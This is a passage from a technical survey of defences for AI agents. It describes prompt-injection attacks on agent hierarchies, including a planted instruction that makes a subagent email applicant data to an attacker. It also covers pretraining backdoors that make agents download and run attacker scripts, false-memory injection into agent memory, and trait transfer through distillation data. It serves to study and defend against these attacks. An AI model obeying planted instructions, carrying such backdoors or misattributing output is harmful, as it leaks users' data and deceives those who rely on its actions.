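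Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let `d1` and `d2` be two states of the company's data that differ only in their secrets, and let `g` be the combined effect of a given series of steps on the data. Then:

```
if  d1 and d2 agree on all public data,
then  g(d1) and g(d2) also agree on all public data
```

So the agent's steps do not copy secrets into public places, but its choice of steps can still reveal something about them. If it emails a supplier to ask for more time only when the company is short of cash, the supplier learns something about the company's finances just from receiving the email. Costa and colleagues decided against a guarantee that covers such cases, because it would essentially forbid the agent to do anything publicly visible after reading a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also points out that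 the formal result applies to only one specific agent loop, and that a policy that accepts yes-or-no answers opens a small gap in it.

### What the AgentDojo tests measured

AgentDojo is a collection of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. Costa and colleagues used a version with 97 user tasks in four environments (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat platform Slack) and 36 attacker goals. They paired every task with every attacker goal in its environment and planted instructions that named the available tools. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

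| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policy check, nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without the policy check | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack.

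The policy check stopped every attack, even in an agent that hid no untrusted text from its model. However, a single untrusted email made the whole conversation untrusted, so the check blocked most of what the agent needed to do next. Hiding untrusted text raised the average completion rate across the four environments from 42% to 50%, compared with 84% for the undefended agent.

Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which fits their results with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 better than those with GPT-4o. With o1, FIDES without the policy check performed 6.3% worse than the undefended agent, and its lead over the simpler checked agent grew from 8 to 16 points. Much of the loss with GPT-4o occurred because the model confused variable names or failed to query the quarantined model.

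Some of the loss was intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks this because it cannot distinguish a bill the user wants paid from one an attacker planted. In about 44% of the banking tasks, what the agent has to do depends on the contents of the data, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. The restrictions would therefore affect a company that wants to automate its invoices more than one that wants its emails summarised.

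The zero in the table depends partly on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a real company has no such list of its attackers' methods. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It did so because a transaction was for a large amount, without opening the untrusted description. The amount was labelled as trusted, even though the sender of a transfer chooses it.

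The FIDES researchers also corrected AgentDojo's scores by hand. AgentDojo had counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but they concluded that none was real. Across all the agents, they discounted cases that included tool calls the policy had blocked, messages the policy allowed, and attacks that changed the agent's text but not its actions. Attacks that change only the text can still harm someone who relies on it.

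Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than defences that filter tools or rearrange the prompt, and lost comparatively little usefulness. Their own experiments tested CaMeL with several agents.

### Three protected agents and a database entry

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an orchestrator agent to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. One subagent could search the applicant database, and another could send Slack messages and emails. Each of the three agents ran its own copy of CaMeL on GPT-5.2, with no security policies set. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

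The database agent and the orchestrator correctly kept the planted text in variables and followed the same plans as they would have without it. But the orchestrator then inserted the summary into a request to the messaging agent, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction as part of the request and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker.

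The messaging agent's software delivered the text as trusted because the label had stayed in the orchestrator, whereas in the earlier experiments a model trusted its peers too readily. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that it is a general problem for hierarchies in which agents call other agents as tools. If such a hierarchy has at least two agents, a tool that returns untrusted data, and an agent that can use one tool's result in a request to another, then some user request will let untrusted data shape another agent's plan.

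Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts:

```
messaging_agent(
    message   = "Send the attached summary to the attached recipient.",
    variables = { recipient: "Julie", summary: <value from the database> }
)
```

The receiving planning model gets only the message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and it passes the variables on with their records of origin.

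To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents. These are the shares of 949 attacks that succeeded with each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
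| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The attacks in this test were written for single agents, so the difference between 0.2% and zero may understate the value of a new protocol. All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL did so by crossing from one agent to another, and an attacker who knew about this weakness could target it, as the researchers did with the applicant database. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, but that doesn't prove it is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which attackers adapted their methods and every leading model failed at least some of the time.

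Most of the drop in task success comes from CaMeL itself. In a separate test with 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

Multi-CaMeL works only if every agent runs on an interpreter that enforces its rules. A supplier's agent could label anything it sends "trusted", and the company could not check how the agent chose that label. The company could require the supplier to sign its labels, but a signature would show only who set them. The safest choice is to treat everything from an outside agent as untrusted, but this brings back the restrictions that made FIDES refuse the banking tasks.

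### Who decides what is trusted

Someone has to choose the labels and write the policies, and the security of the whole system depends on those choices. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests because any selection would have been arbitrary and would have influenced the results. Some labels can come from existing information. Costa and colleagues take an email's permitted readers from its address lines, and mail servers can confirm the sender's domain. They also mention marking a document as trusted after it passes an injection filter, the kind of filter EchoLeak got past, but warn that this weakens the guarantee.

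The opposite problem is that labels can spread too widely. If a model reads fifty emails and uses only one, its answer gets the restrictions of all fifty. Costa and colleagues describe a proposal by Siddiqui and colleagues to find a subset of the inputs that leads to much the same answer, regenerate the answer from those inputs alone, and apply only their labels. This lets the agent do more, but the system has to estimate which inputs mattered.

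Labels also do not stop untrusted text from misleading people. If a user asks FIDES to summarise her emails and send the result to a colleague, one of those emails can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. FIDES will send it, because the user chose the action and the recipient. A company can also require the content to be trusted, but then the agent can no longer summarise emails from outside.

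### Working out which text guided an action

CaMeL and FIDES restrict what an agent can do in advance. An investigator may instead want to know which input caused an action that has already happened. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, a program that searches an agent's log for such influence. It first builds a graph of where each piece of content entered and where it went, including any time the agent spent with it in storage. For each risky action, it then looks for two kinds of evidence:

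- It compares the wording and meaning of the action's contents with earlier inputs. This can reveal a confidential note that the agent has paraphrased in a report.
- If it finds no similarity, it removes an input or replaces it with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have taken the action. This can reveal a web page that made the agent choose a different tool without leaving any of its words in the result.

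The second test yields what Wang and colleagues call an inferred record.

Cai and colleagues built a test set of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a real flow from an untrusted source to a risky action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the flows it missed involved repeated paraphrasing, and most of the false alarms involved texts on the same topic. The analysis took a quarter of a second per step on average.

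A comparison program based on FIDES found only 108 flows, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. These results reveal little about FIDES as a defence, because FIDES is designed to assume that a model's output depends on everything the model has read, so it will flag many harmless flows. The program also raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses and may reflect how it was set up there. Wang and colleagues list NeuroTaint and FIDES as not yet peer-reviewed, while CaMeL has passed review.

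NeuroTaint's detection rate was 94% in the main test, which used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, but fell to 55% with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues explain that stronger models often refuse the planted instruction, so there is no flow to find. The test counts these refusals as misses because it labels each scenario by its expected outcome. It therefore cannot show how well NeuroTaint works on current models.

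*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AttnLocate, a system that measures the model's attention to each part of its input while the model writes a tool call. A small neural network, trained on examples of successful attacks, then marks the passage that appears to have guided the call. AttnLocate looks up who supplied that passage and raises an alarm if the supplier lacks the authority for the action. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, it does not assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Gao and colleagues tested it on attacks hidden in them.

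Across ten configurations of fairly small open models, AttnLocate detected 93.4% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the harmless cases. At that rate, an agent making a hundred legitimate tool calls a day would set off about seven false alarms. The detection rate fell from 97% for very short inputs to 86% for those above 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and a single long document can exceed that length. The tests used existing collections of attacks, so they don't show how well AttnLocate would detect attacks designed to keep the model's attention away from the planted text.

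AttnLocate needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents a model over the internet cannot use it unless the provider builds it in. It also relies on the agent's software to record who supplied each part of the input. If the mail-reading agent has already copied the account number into an unlabelled record, AttnLocate can find the number but will attribute it to the record instead of the email.

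## Poisoned training data and agent memory

CaMeL, FIDES and AttnLocate track text that an agent reads while it works. An agent also acts on material it took in earlier, such as the documents its model trained on and the notes it saved in past sessions. An attacker can poison this data by planting harmful material in it. By the time the planted material affects an action, the original text is usually no longer in the model's context or in anyone else's view.

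### A backdoor from 250 documents

Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of public web text, a stage called pretraining. Almost anyone can add to that text by publishing a page. An attacker might use this to plant a backdoor, a behaviour the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

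Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The team chose this low-stakes behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many harmful behaviours can be measured only after further training.

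The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each model's training data. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of clean data, they also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as much data. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

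The test used 300 text excerpts, each with and without the trigger at the end. The team measured how unpredictable each continuation was (its perplexity). A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The poisoned models wrote normally without the trigger.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A graph in Anthropic's account of the study shows that the smallest model was the least affected, with a final rise of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. If the share of training data had been decisive, the smallest model would have been the most affected.

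The pattern also held for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and similar-looking phrases rarely set off the switch. In a third experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, training the finished model further on a smaller dataset, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor's success.

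### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed share

If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a model of any size, more training data offers no protection, and the added data usually comes from more sources that nobody has checked. If an attack instead needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study, and adding clean data would raise that number.

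A developer who could vouch for the origin of 99.99% of 200 million documents would still have 20,000 of unknown origin, 80 times as many as the attack needs.

The attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would get that far. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and simulated the rest without posting anything:

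```
page has a comment section                    3.4%
comment survives conversion to plain text    71.9%
page survives the developer's filters         5.5%
all three                                     0.13%
```

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which is feasible with automated posting. Advertisements do not work because the crawler doesn't save their text.

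The two results don't combine neatly, because 250 simulated comments would contain far less poisoned text than the documents in the 250-document study. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of the false claims meaningfully intact.

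### Agents that keep a backdoor through later training

The largest model in the 250-document study had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic states that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

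In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dangerous backdoor survives later training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained them on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. One trigger was a string of rare characters. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic, so the attacker would not have to plant it.

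These are the shares of test requests on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Model size | Rare characters | File path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The poisoned documents behind these figures looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software change, and stated that the trigger calls for the command. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent were much less effective, reaching 3.2% for the file path at the largest size. The documents that resembled technical writing are also harder to filter out. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general ability tests and the clean one scored 58.3%, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

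However, the attack needed far more than 250 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single run, and the rate was lower, at 0.8%, in a run with twenty times as much poison. The 250-document figure therefore applies to the gibberish backdoor and is not a general threshold.

What the poison teaches also affects whether larger models are more at risk. Graf and colleagues used poisoned comments to make models favour one company over a competitor. After clean post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A preference between companies can show up in many kinds of conversations, so later training may have more chances to change it than to change a response to a rare trigger. Both studies used models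 far smaller than commercial ones.

### How a false memory outlives its source

An agent's memory is a store of notes that software searches at the start of a new session, because the model itself retains nothing from the last one. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give an example that would fit the company with the three invoice agents:

1. The agent reads an email that falsely describes a user preference for forwarding outgoing invoices to a certain address.
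2. At the end of the session, the memory system saves a note such as "User wants outgoing invoices forwarded to this address."
3. The session closes, and the email is no longer in the model's context.
4. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to send an invoice. The memory system finds the note and puts it in front of the model together with the request.
5. The agent sends the invoice and forwards a copy to the attacker.

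The second step corrupts the record by recording a stranger's claim as the user's wish. A filter that checks the later session for suspicious emails will find none.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks with 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. The attacker could alter the document but had no access to the memory or the later conversation. A pair of models used trial and error to refine one reusable passage instructing the assistant to save whatever false memory the attacker inserted.

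GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, saving only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence an agent's actions. The researchers also tried some defences, which worked unevenly across models and against attackers who adapted.

A saved memory has no effect until the software retrieves it. Many systems convert each note and each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieve the notes closest to the request. An attacker can exploit this by guessing what the user will ask and wording the memory to match those questions as closely as possible. In tests that required the memory to be saved, retrieved and used, the attacks changed the assistant's behaviour as intended in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations. In agent tasks related to the false memory, the figure reached 66%. Both results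 come from a setup in which separate software manages the memory.

Yang and colleagues tracked a false entry in an agent's memory over many sessions. They planted one instruction in one tool result, then had the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, continue with ordinary tasks in 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions. All five memory systems they compared were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the planted text to each system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%.

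The paper distinguishes persistence from propagation. A false entry persists if the software keeps retrieving the original note, and it propagates if it leads to further notes, for instance when the agent forwards an invoice and then saves a record of doing so. The test software leaves retrieved memories out of what it saves after each session, so retrieving an old note doesn't create another copy of it. A product without that precaution might spread false entries faster.

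An attacker may not need a document to poison an agent's memory. Chu describes an attack called MINJA, which plants false memories through ordinary-looking queries to the agent and succeeded in 98.2% of attempts. The attack matters most where several people share one agent and its memory.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes eagerly makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison. Saving less would therefore reduce the risk but hurt performance on those tasks. The paper also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks.

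### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

In principle, a careful reader could find a false bank account in an agent's memory or a strange command in a training document. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes a case in which there seems to be nothing for a reader to find. The full experiments have since appeared in Nature as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

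Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to favour owls, acted as the teacher and continued lists of numbers. The researchers removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% afterwards. Students trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher showed no such shift.

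Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model behave badly in general, and had this teacher model generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. A student model trained on the rest gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. In another test, the team trained a student on the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, after removing wrong answers and any sign of bad behaviour. About 8% of the student's answers were harmful or hostile, compared with less than 1% for controls.

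The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same or a closely matched base model. A mathematical result in the article suggests why. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose two copies start with identical parameters, and the teacher changes slightly in a direction `d_T` as it learns the trait. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any subject, its own change `d_S` satisfies:

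```
d_T · d_S  ≥  0
```

So the student never moves away from the teacher, and except in rare cases it moves partly in the same direction as the teacher did, which also brings it closer to the trait. The same adjustment would have a different effect in a model with a different starting point. The proof covers only one small training step, while real training takes many.

The team also put the number lists into a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, and its choice of animal did not change. A model therefore cannot identify the trait simply by reading the data, so it is doubtful that a model used to inspect the data would detect it.

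How general the effect is remains disputed. In open-weight models, preferences for some animals did not transfer at all, for unknown reasons, and Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the traits they tested simplistic and the mechanism unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check the explanation against the GPT-4.1 results.

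*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a student agent learned its teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks. Keyword filters had removed any mention of the action from the records, but such filters are a weaker check than the ones in the owl experiment.

### Poison that crosses between model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a variant of the attack that can make it unsafe to train even on output from an unrelated model. They told Gemma 3 to love a certain subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 everyday requests briefly. After filtering out every detectable reference to the subject, they trained other models on the answers, and GPT-4.1 picked up the preference. In a further test with Reagan as the subject, Qwen3 14B named him in 96% of answers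 to questions about favourites, Llama 3.1 8B in 74% and Gemma 4 12B in only 6%, while models trained on clean data never named him.

None of the eleven defences that inspect or alter the data reliably removed the poison. In one, a model given a full description of the attack searched for suspicious answers. In another, a model paraphrased every answer.

The signal in the pro-British data is easier to explain than the one in the number lists. The answers that the informed model removed include "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a party shopping list with "bin liners", so the style of the text may carry some of the preference. Filtering out the obvious cases did not stop the preference from spreading.

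The success of this attack depended on the share of the training data that was poisoned. Two thousand poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. A developer can therefore weaken the attack by adding clean data, which would not have helped against the gibberish backdoor's 250 documents.

If neither a person nor a model can reliably find the trait in the data, a developer has to know where the data came from. The record should include the teacher's prompt and any earlier fine-tuning as well as the model's name, because the owl teacher and the unprompted control were both GPT-4.1 nano and the name alone would not distinguish them. Even a complete record is useful only if the developer has reason to trust the teacher, and a teacher can have a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

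### Signing datasets

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track where data came from, check its integrity with hashes, and use digital signatures to authenticate later revisions.

A dataset's publisher can sign a list of every file's hash, so that anyone who downloads the dataset can detect a changed, missing or added file.

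Some datasets contain only web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers could buy addresses on such a list and put new content there. If the list included a hash of each original page, the developer's software would detect the substitution and could reject the page.

A signed dataset can still be poisoned, just as the forged invoice could have perfect integrity. If an attacker posts 250 poisoned documents in March and the publisher collects and signs the data in April, the signature covers those documents too. An attacker could also edit a Wikipedia article shortly before someone copies it. Signing the number lists from the owl-preferring teacher model would prove that nobody had altered them since publication, but a student model trained on them would still come to prefer owls.

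The signature does help after someone discovers the poison. If each document has its own hash and a recorded source, the developer can look up which datasets contain documents from the attacker's website.

### Signing models

A developer can sign a model's parameter files in the same way. A company that downloads the model can then check that nobody has modified the files since the developer signed them. But the signature would also be valid on Hu and colleagues' poisoned agent, because the backdoor would already be in the files when the developer signed them.

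A more useful record would also include the hashes of the training datasets and the identity of any teacher model. The developer could then trace a bad document to every model trained on it, and to every student of those models.

Repairing the affected models is harder than finding them. A developer cannot directly delete a document from a trained model. Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor but is not guaranteed to remove it. The developer can return to a copy saved before the model was trained on any poisoned documents, but if 250 of them are scattered evenly through the data, the first appears on average after only 0.4% of the training, so almost all of the training would have to be repeated.

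Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check the agent's actions, for example by allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. Whatever the trigger, the agent must run the download command to cause this harm, and software outside the model can block that command.

### Source fields and rollback for memories

Memories are easier to repair because they are separate entries. Each entry needs a few extra fields, which might look like this for the forwarding instruction:

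```
entry         M-207
text          User wants outgoing invoices forwarded to this address
source        email 8812, outside sender
saved in      session 41
derived from  none
```

The software around the model should record the source, because a model misled by the email might enter "user". When the memory system merges several entries, the new entry has to list all their sources, and their origin labels combine as in FIDES. If the source is preserved, the agent could still use an outside email to remember a delivery date, but its software would block it from forwarding invoices based on one.

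Suppose the company discovers in session 60 that email 8812 was malicious. Deleting M-207 is not enough. In session 45, the agent forwarded an invoice and saved a note about it, M-231. In session 52, the memory system combined that note with others into a summary of how the company handles invoices, M-260. Either could lead the agent to continue forwarding. A complete rollback would take these steps:

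1. Suspend every entry whose source is email 8812.
2. Follow the "derived from" fields forwards to find M-231, M-260 and any other descendants, and suspend those too.
3. Find every session in which the agent retrieved one of these entries, and check what it saved or did there.
4. Rebuild mixed entries such as M-260 from their remaining sources, so that the company doesn't lose the legitimate parts.
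5. List all actions outside the memory, such as emails and payments, for a person to deal with.

The third step catches influence that the fields don't record, such as a note that changed the agent's choice of tool. But the agent may have retrieved the note and ignored it, so undoing everything from those sessions would destroy good work. Rerunning the agent's step without the note, as NeuroTaint does with suspicious inputs, can help show whether the note influenced it.

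Wang and colleagues' survey lists memory lineage and recovery testing among the open problems. Yang and colleagues' benchmark measures how far a false entry spreads, which is the information a rollback needs, but it does not test a rollback. A rollback also cannot retrieve the invoices that the agent has already forwarded.

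## Proving which agent and model produced an output

A company that downloads a model can check the developer's signature on its files, but a company that receives only text has no files to check. Suppose the company in the invoice example hires an outside service to vet new suppliers. The service's agent, supposedly running on an expensive model, sends a report stating that the new bank account belongs to the supplier. The service is also the agent's host, meaning it controls the computer the agent runs on, so it could have used a cheaper model, changed the prompt or typed the sentence by hand. It also holds the agent's private key, so the report would carry a valid signature in each case.

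*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. Other discrepancies are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies' versions of the open-weight model Kimi K2 were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone noticed.

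### An identity document with instructions for checking

VET stands for Verifiable Execution Traces. Its central file, the Agent Identity Document, lists an agent's model and tools and states how to verify each of them. Shortened and put into words, the sample document for a trading agent looks like this:

```
agent        VeriTradeBot
model        gpt-4o-2024-05-13, at api.openai.com
  request    hash of the code that builds it
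  reply      hash of the code that reads it
  proof      notarized connection, notary's public key
tool         PriceFeedAPI, at api.coingecko.com
  request    hash of the code that builds it
  reply      hash of the code that reads it
  proof      agreement among a committee of 7 machines
```

The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, so an agent with a different model has a different identifier. The capability-bound certificates described earlier also contain a hash of an agent's tools, but they establish what the agent may use. VET attaches a proof to each step of a run. The receiver checks every proof against the document and then checks that the steps are consistent with each other, for example that the price in the model's prompt is the one the price service returned. An attacker who can forge the proof for any one component can defeat the check.

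### What each kind of proof requires one to trust

**Trusted hardware** is a protected area of a processor that the host cannot read or alter. It runs a program and signs an attestation identifying the program. An agent with an open-weight model can run the model inside this area, which takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as running it normally. If the agent rents its model over the internet, the provider would have to change its servers to do the same. Grigor and colleagues therefore put only a proxy in the protected area, which forwards requests to the provider and attests to what passed in each direction. The output's receiver has to trust the hardware's maker and design, although researchers have extracted keys from such hardware. The agent's owner also has to trust the proxy with the unencrypted prompts.

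**Succinct cryptographic proofs** need no special hardware or witness. The prover rewrites the computation as a system of equations and produces a short proof that the output follows from the input. Anyone can check the proof quickly without repeating the computation, and the prover can keep the model's parameters secret. However, producing the proof is slow. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters. For language models, Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that takes 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for Llama 2 7B. Another system takes 803 seconds per token for the 13-billion-parameter version, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. Zhou gives a far lower figure, about two minutes per proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, but took it from another team's published work without rebuilding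 the system.

**Notarized connections**, also called web proofs, are the method VET favours for rented models. An ordinary encrypted web connection uses a protocol called TLS, which assures the host that a reply came from the provider's server. The host cannot pass that assurance on, because both ends of the connection hold the same session keys and the host could have written the reply itself. A third computer, the notary, closes this gap:

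1. The host and the notary open the connection to the provider together. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The host sends the request and reads the reply. The notary handles only encrypted data.
3. The notary signs a short value that fixes the contents of the exchange without revealing them.
4. The host shows the receiver the relevant parts of the exchange and withholds secrets such as its password for the service. The receiver checks these parts against the notary's signature.

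The provider does not have to change anything. But the receiver has to trust the notary, since a host that obtained the notary's signing key could forge exchanges.

### The price of a notary

Grigor and colleagues timed requests of 500 bytes with replies of 1 kilobyte. Each request also repeats the conversation so far, so later messages take longer to notarize:

| Model | Direct | Hardware proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
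|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

They say notarized calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. That fits the average for Haiku, 4.2 seconds per message over a 32-message session. But by the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long as they did without a notary, and the fastest model took almost eight times as long. An agent can limit this growth by summarising older parts of the conversation. Running the notary on trusted hardware, which makes it harder to corrupt, added about 12% to session time.

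The trading agent VeriTrade combines two of the methods. It fetches market data through a hardware proxy, since the data is public and doesn't need to be kept secret, and notarizes its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. A notarized trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds through a proxy, a difference that doesn't matter for an agent that trades every few hours.

### What a dishonest host can still do

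VET assumes that the model provider is honest. A notarized exchange shows that OpenAI's server answered a request for GPT-4o, but not which model computed the answer. The supplier-vetting service could not secretly replace a rented model with its own, but the company would have to trust the provider to run the requested model.

The host can also choose which genuine outputs to show. If the vetting agent reports doubts about the account nine times out of ten, the host can run it until it produces a favourable report, then deliver only that one, with valid proofs. It can also delay a report or reuse last month's proof, because VET does not yet prove that an output is fresh. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim only to authenticate outputs, and leave independence from the host as a goal. Their design also covers only a single model that calls tools one after another, so it would need to be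 extended to handle agents working in parallel.

### Attribution that survives copying

A VET proof is stored in a separate file from the text, so an employee who pastes two paragraphs of the vetting report into an email leaves the proof behind. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) instead puts the evidence into the choice of words, so that an auditor can work out which of several agents wrote each passage.

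A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Nian and colleagues change the scores before the model's software chooses:

1. The software shuffles the vocabulary into an order determined by the agent's secret key and the previous token.
2. It adds a faint pattern to the shuffled scores, raising some positions and lowering others.
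3. It puts the vocabulary back in its original order and chooses a token in the usual way.

Over many tokens, the agent uses words from the raised positions slightly more often than chance. The auditor has a register of all the agents' keys. For each key, the auditor's program repeats the shuffle, looks up how far the pattern raised or lowered each token in the text, and averages the result over 64 tokens. The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch. A sudden change in its lead over the other agents suggests that another agent took over.

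The team tested groups of four, five and six agents running Llama 3.1 8B. The program attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent, depending on the group's size and structure. Giving each agent its own key in an older watermarking scheme was 2 to 7 percentage points less accurate, and GPT-5 mini, working from the text alone, got at most about a third right. Adding eight unused keys to a register of four made almost no difference. The signal didn't measurably lower scores on arithmetic and school mathematics, but each test had only 100 problems, so a small loss could have gone undetected.

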